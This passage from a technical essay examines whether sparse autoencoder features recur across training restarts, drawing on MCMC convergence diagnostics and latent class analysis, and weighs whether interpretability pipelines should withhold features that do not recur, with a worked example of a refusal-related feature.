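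W is the average variance within a chain, and the numerator estimates the total variance from all the chains. If the chains agree, the ratio is close to 1. If they have settled in different places, the total variance is larger than W, and R-hat rises.

For many years the recommended limit for R-hat was 1.1. Gelman and Rubin reasoned in 1992 that running the chains longer would improve the precision very little once R-hat was below this value. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues lowered the limit to 1.01 in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019). Chains can move together early and spread out again later, so R-hat sometimes fell below 1.1 well before they had converged. It fell below 1.01 before convergence much less often.

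The old R-hat limit of 1.1 allowed large differences between chains. If three of four long chains have the same mean and the fourth is off by δ standard deviations, R-hat is approximately √(1 + δ²/4). The fourth chain could therefore be off by up to 0.92 standard deviations and still pass, compared with 0.28 under a limit of 1.01.

Some problems required a different score as well as a stricter limit. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains with the same mean, one of which had only a third of the variance of the others. The traditional R-hat stayed near 1 because it compares means. To detect the faulty chain, they had to use ranks and distances from the median. Similarly, no threshold on decoder cosines can detect that two features with the same direction are active on different inputs.

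*On the use of a local $\hat{R}$ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (2022) notes that even the improved R-hat has an arbitrary threshold and examines one parameter at a time, so it can miss disagreement about how parameters depend on each other. Vehtari and colleagues present their thresholds as first checks to adapt to each application. They also recommend running at least four chains from diverse starting points and separately testing whether the chains contain enough information.

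The 0.7 cosine threshold has had much less testing than the 1.1 limit had when statisticians replaced it. SAE researchers also have a harder problem, because Markov chains should all eventually agree on a known target distribution, while an SAE may have several equally good solutions.

### Choosing thresholds for a restart test

1. **State the claim.** The claim determines whether to compare directions, activations or the effects of removing a feature. It also determines the recurrence threshold. A feature that appears in half of all runs may be worth investigating, but a report that calls it a standard part of the model needs a much higher rate.

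2. **Build the null.** Choose the null that fits the claim, and use the same number of features, the same matching rule and the same number of runs as in the real test.

3. **Fix the thresholds before looking at the results.** Li fitted two cosine thresholds on a separate development setting and froze them before measuring the main ones. Li also fixed the output bound, two controls and how large a difference would count. If a control passes at a rate q, the real pairs must exceed it by more than

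$$m(q)=\min\{0.1,\;(1-q)/2\}$$

With a control at zero, the real rate must therefore exceed 10%. In Li's hardest setting, 11.9% of pairs passed with an error bound of 0.25. Only 7.5% passed with a bound of 0.1, so someone who chose the bound after seeing the results could have obtained either verdict. Li also marked every analysis added later, so readers can tell which results the plan covered.

4. **Report the curve.** Plot the share of features that meet the recurrence threshold against the matching threshold, and draw the null on the same axes. Gerasimov and colleagues did this for trained and untrained versions of GPT-2. Mourer and colleagues use a similar plot for clustering, showing stability at increasing levels of added noise until a single cluster becomes the best description. The threshold fixed in advance is then one marked point on the curve. If the real and null curves stay far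 apart from 0.4 to 0.9, choosing 0.6 or 0.8 instead of 0.7 would change the percentage but not the conclusion. If they separate only near 0.7, the conclusion depends on a value originally chosen to compare GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes.

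## Whether an interpretability pipeline should withhold features

An interpretability pipeline trains an SAE on a model's activations, has a language model explain each feature, and publishes the results. A user who sees the dictionary from only one run cannot tell which of its features another seed would also have produced.

A pipeline that trains several SAEs could reject the whole dictionary when too few features recur across them, withhold only the features with low recurrence rates, or publish every feature with its recurrence rate.

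The number of features a pipeline withholds depends heavily on the cutoff for recurrence rate. In the main GPT-2 dictionary of Gerasimov and colleagues, withholding features with a rate of 0.05 or less would remove about 1,600 of 16,384. Withholding all features with a rate below 0.95 would remove about 7,800, most of which recur in some runs.

### The case for withholding

Song and colleagues argue that if two groups train SAEs on the same model and get different features, neither can easily replicate the other's explanations or circuits (sets of features that work together). They add that explaining thousands of features takes a lot of work, and that an explanation carries over to a new SAE only if the feature has a match there.

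The reuse argument is weaker when everyone works with the same published dictionary, because explanations of its features then carry over regardless of how often those features recur across restarts. But sharing one dictionary doesn't show that another group would have found the same features independently.

Song and colleagues also consider SAEs that a company trains on private data. Outsiders can't check the explanations against the data, so recurrence gives them some reason to believe a feature is more than an accident of one run. The company could let them check recurrence by releasing two dictionaries, since comparing decoder directions requires no data.

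Agreement between restarts can also help in choosing an SAE's sparsity. Song and colleagues point out that reconstruction keeps improving as a TopK SAE uses more features per token, whereas agreement falls when it uses too many or too few. A pipeline that rejects a dictionary could therefore retrain at a different sparsity. It would still need to check reconstruction, because Delisle and Tan's most repeatable SAE reconstructed the activations worst.

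Song and colleagues ask researchers to report consistency scores routinely, ideally alongside how often the features fire, but they do not recommend withholding features. They think features from a single run are worth exploring, but want stronger claims, such as those about causes or safety, to be backed by measured stability.

Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" requirement for certain applications, including overseeing and steering models. They argue that if two SAEs uncover different candidate mechanisms, they cannot both be correct. That is true if each dictionary is supposed to be the one true set of parts, but not if the dictionaries are partial lists, because each may contain real features that the other lacks. Two dictionaries can also describe the same plane exactly using different axes.

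Their own results are a reason not to select dictionaries by stability alone. They compared four types of SAE on Pythia 160M using four practical tests. The first measures the language model's prediction loss when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions. The others test how well features detect known concepts, whether removing features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, and whether removing a feature affects only the intended classifier.

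| SAE | Dictionary cosine between runs | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Concept detection | Cue removal | Selective removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 3.974 | 0.909 | 0.381 | 0.043 |
| AbsTopK | 0.87 | 4.004 | 0.906 | 0.330 | 0.031 |
| iSAE | 0.86 | 4.003 | 0.907 | 0.348 | 0.043 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.80 | 3.906 | 0.908 | 0.293 | 0.044 |

AbsTopK had the most repeatable dictionary but did worst on three of the four tests, two of them by tiny margins. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the cue-removal test may favour TopK. Four SAEs are too few to show that stability does harm, but a pipeline that selected the most repeatable of these four would have missed the most useful one.

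### The case against withholding

Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as one useful way to divide activation space into categories, which can be divided further. If no division is uniquely correct, a feature that does not recur across restarts may be as good as one that does.

Withholding unmatched features would also remove some that people can understand. One of Paulo and Belrose's features responded to definite articles and other common words in legal text such as disclaimers and licences. Its explanation scored 0.91, compared with an average of 0.72 for the SAEs they examined. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and the cosine between the two was 0.27. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its high score, so it is not typical. But a significant number of unmatched features fired more often than the features that all nine runs shared.

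The legal feature's high score does not show that the feature is a unit in the model's computation, because randomized networks also yield well-explained features.

For some purposes, a feature can be useful even if another seed would not have found it. Someone who wants to detect legal text can test the feature on labelled documents, and its accuracy there does not depend on other seeds. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen random decoders would almost certainly fail a restart test, yet they detected concepts almost as accurately as trained decoders.

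Direct tests also have a weakness when there are many features to choose from. Suppose an analyst tests 16,384 features unrelated to a concept on 100 examples, half of which contain the concept. Each feature classifies about 50 examples correctly, but the best one will classify about 70 correctly by chance. The analyst has to test that feature again on new examples before relying on it.

Song and colleagues reply that even a merely useful decomposition is worth more to science if its parts are stable. This argument is persuasive for a theory that builds on many features, where one arbitrary feature could undermine the rest, but much less so for a single detector that has passed a test on new data.

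### Three claims about a feature

Whether a pipeline should withhold a feature depends on what its users will claim about it.

When a feature recurs across optimizer restarts, it is less likely to be an accident of one seed, which supports the claim that the model has that feature. However, the analyst also needs to know how often features recur in an untrained copy of the network. Failure to recur is weaker evidence against the claim, because the other runs may have missed a real feature or split the same subspace along different axes. If a feature does not recur, the pipeline should therefore withhold the claim but can keep the feature as a candidate.

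An experiment can settle whether a direction changes a model's behaviour. The analyst adds or removes the direction, measures the model's output, and compares the result with the effect of random directions of the same size. The result is about one vector, so it remains true even if no other SAE finds that vector. Nelson and colleagues and Song and colleagues both say that steering depends on well-defined features. They are right if the user also wants to claim that the feature's explanation is why the intervention works, which the experiment alone doesn't establish.

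Restart disagreement is most relevant to the claim that a run has found all the features. In Paulo and Belrose's nine runs, 35% of features had no match in any other run. That is about 11,500 features per run and 103,000 across all nine, more than three times the size of one dictionary, though nobody knows how many of them are real.

Withholding these features could mislead someone who searches the list for features related to deception, finds none, and concludes that the model has none. A pipeline that withholds features should at least report how many it removed and let users look at them.

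Rejecting the whole dictionary is reasonable when its features recur across restarts no more often than features from an untrained copy of the network. The restarts then provide no evidence that the dictionary describes anything the network learned. A direction from a rejected dictionary may still pass a direct test of its effect on behaviour.

### Warnings in mixture modelling

Social scientists have long faced a similar problem with latent class analysis, which sorts people into hidden groups by their survey answers, and growth mixture models, which sort them by how they change over time. Both rely on algorithms that can stop at a local maximum of the likelihood, so researchers run them from many random starts.

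Mplus, a popular program for these models, warns the user that "the solution may not be trustworthy due to local maxima" if the best likelihood is not replicated, and advises using more starts. Lee (2007), in *Random Starts*, a thread on the program's discussion forum, asked what to do about this warning after fitting four classes from 500 starts. Bengt Muthén, one of the program's developers, replied that if many more starts still failed to replicate the best value, the user might be trying to extract too many classes. *Latent class regression improves the predictive acuity and clinical utility*, a study of heart failure patients, similarly attributes the problem to either too few starts or a model structure that does not suit the data.

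The warning is based only on the likelihood, so solutions can disagree about the classes without triggering it. Another user in the same thread got no warning for a three-class model whose two best log-likelihoods were −8082.75 and −8083.56. On Muthén's advice, the user compared the two solutions and found that they had different kinds of classes. An SAE pipeline that compared only the final losses of its runs could miss the same kind of disagreement.

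Hipp and Bauer (2006) studied local solutions in growth mixture models and made recommendations about multiple starting values. *Investigating the Feasibility of Using Mplus* (Li, Harring and Macready, 2014) built on that work by simulating 900 people in three classes. When the fitted model had the correct three classes, the solution with the highest likelihood was also the most frequent one in 92% of cases. With four classes, this fell to 55%. The paper's published averages imply about 58% for two classes, so poor replication could mean too few classes as well as too many. Increasing the starts from 25 to 200 reduced the share of local solutions from 13.7% to 5.1%.

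Researchers can reject a solution that fails to replicate, or they can report how often it replicated. In *Growth trajectories of intrinsic value beliefs in mathematics and French*, the fit statistics favoured six classes of school pupils, but the researchers used five because the best likelihood for six did not replicate despite many random starts, and the sixth class added nothing informative. *Challenges in modelling the random structure correctly in growth mixture models* instead reports the rate of agreement for each model, so readers can see how repeatable each solution was. In one family of models, agreement among the best starts fell from 100% with two or three classes to 0.2% with eleven.

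Most readers get less information than that. In *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology*, Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues (2025) examined 313 analyses published between 2013 and 2023. Researchers did not report starting values for 84% of them and shared code for only five. Mplus was by far the most common software, so its built-in warning evidently does not ensure that readers learn about the starts. An SAE pipeline could avoid this by storing each feature's recurrence rate in the same record as its explanation.

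Rejecting a whole solution also makes more sense for latent classes than for SAE features. Each person's class probabilities add up to one, so changing one class changes the others. In an SAE, thousands of features can recur in nearly every run while others in the same dictionary do not, and there is little reason to discard the recurring features because of the rest.

### The stability principle

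The case for withholding has a more general version in statistics. In *Veridical Data Science*, Yu and Kumbier (2019) call stability "a prerequisite for knowledge" and propose that analysts interpret only results that survive reasonable changes to the data or the method, including new random initial values.

In their procedure, the analyst first screens out models that predict poorly, then measures how much the results vary among the rest. This order matters for SAEs because, if a feature is missing only from runs that reconstruct the activations badly, its absence is weak evidence against it.

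The principle restricts what analysts should interpret, not what they should publish. When a method selects features from a fixed list, Yu and Kumbier suggest reporting how often it selects each one, which is much like a recurrence rate. They say the required level of stability depends on the needs of each field, and ask analysts to justify their choices in writing. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (2025), an update of this framework, recommends checking stability as often as resources allow and documenting every check.

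### Current SAE reporting and the cost of restarts

According to Song and colleagues, researchers usually judge SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity, and often under-report instability. Users can't always measure instability from published SAEs either. Gemma Scope's SAEs, for example, all started from one seed, so no two form a restart pair, and a user who wants recurrence rates has to train new ones.

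Restarts are practical for small SAEs. Nelson and colleagues took about four hours to train a TopK SAE with 4,096 features on 512 million activations from Pythia 160M. At that rate, five runs would take about 20 hours, and the 60 runs needed to show that a single feature recurs more than 95% of the time would take about ten days.

Part of those four hours is spent running the language model to produce the activations. Several SAEs could train on the same activations at once, so extra runs should take less compute than the first. The compute needed grows with the size of the model and the dictionary, and restarting every SAE in a large collection may be impractical. The developers could instead restart a sample, which would show roughly what share of features recurs. A classifier trained on the sample could then estimate which features in similar SAEs are likely to be stable.

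### Publishing a subspace instead

A pipeline can sometimes replace unstable features with something more repeatable. It could build a new dictionary from features pooled across runs, or publish the subspace that a group of unstable features shares, with one explanation for the whole group. For a plane that represents the days of the week, the explanation would describe the week rather than each arbitrary axis.

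To check that a subspace recurs, let the columns of U and V be perpendicular unit vectors that span the r-dimensional subspaces from two runs. Their overlap is

$$\frac{1}{r}\,\lVert U^{\mathsf T}V\rVert_F^2$$

which is the sum of the squared cosines between the two sets of vectors, divided by r. It equals 1 if the subspaces are the same and averages r/d for random subspaces in d dimensions. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, two random planes overlap by about 0.3%, but two random 450-dimensional subspaces overlap by 59%. An overlap of 80% would therefore be strong evidence for a plane and much less impressive for the larger subspace.

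Yu and Kumbier warn that analysts may overfit if they find one result unstable and then try others on the same data. Anyone searching for stable groups of features should therefore find the groups in some runs and test them in others, using new text for any tests that involve activations.

### A feature found in two of five runs

Suppose a pipeline trains five SAEs on a language model, and one of them has a feature whose explanation is "refusing a request". On a new set of harmful prompts, the model refuses 90% of the time. Removing the feature lowers this to 60%, while removing random directions of the same size leaves it at about 90%. One of the other four runs has a matching feature, with a cosine similarity above 0.7, so the feature appears in two runs out of five.

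The feature's recurrence rate is 1 in 4, or 25%, excluding the run that supplied it, since that run cannot also confirm it. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is 0.6% to 81%, so the restarts reveal little about how common the feature is. They do make it very unlikely that the feature recurs in 95% of runs, because such a feature would match in at most one of four runs only about 0.05% of the time.

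The three policies would treat this feature differently. Rejecting the dictionary would remove it regardless of its effect. Withholding features below a rate of 0.5 would also remove it, while withholding only those at 0.05 or below would keep it. Publishing everything would keep it with its rate attached. This last policy is the best one here, because the experiment has already established something useful about the feature. What remains is to work out how to describe it, which takes a few further checks:

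1. **Compare the losses.** If the three runs without a match reconstruct much worse than the other two, they are poor witnesses. The analyst should replace them with better runs and calculate the rate again.
2. **Look at the near misses.** A best cosine of 0.68 in the other runs would mean something very different from 0.15.
3. **Remove the matched feature.** If this also lowers refusals to about 60%, the two runs agree about the effect as well as the direction. If it doesn't, the match is only geometric.
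4. **Examine the prompts on which the feature is active.** If the three other SAEs reconstruct the activations on these prompts unusually badly, they have probably missed something. If they reconstruct them just as well, they may represent the same information with different features.
5. **Remove those other features together.** The analyst identifies them on one set of prompts and removes them on another. If refusals again fall to about 60%, the effect recurs even though the original direction doesn't, and the pipeline should report the group.

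Suppose the losses are similar, the matched feature has the same effect, and removing a small group of features in each of the other three runs also lowers refusals to about 60%. The pipeline should then publish the direction, the size of its effect and the result for random directions. It should also report that one of the four other runs contained a match, and that removing a group of features had a similar effect in each of the remaining three.

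The entry can state that removing this direction makes the model refuse less often on prompts like those tested. It should not call the direction the model's refusal feature, because three runs divided the same behaviour differently. The direction may also miss some refusals, since the model still refused 60% of the prompts with it removed. A developer who wants to use it as a monitor must first measure how many refusals it misses.
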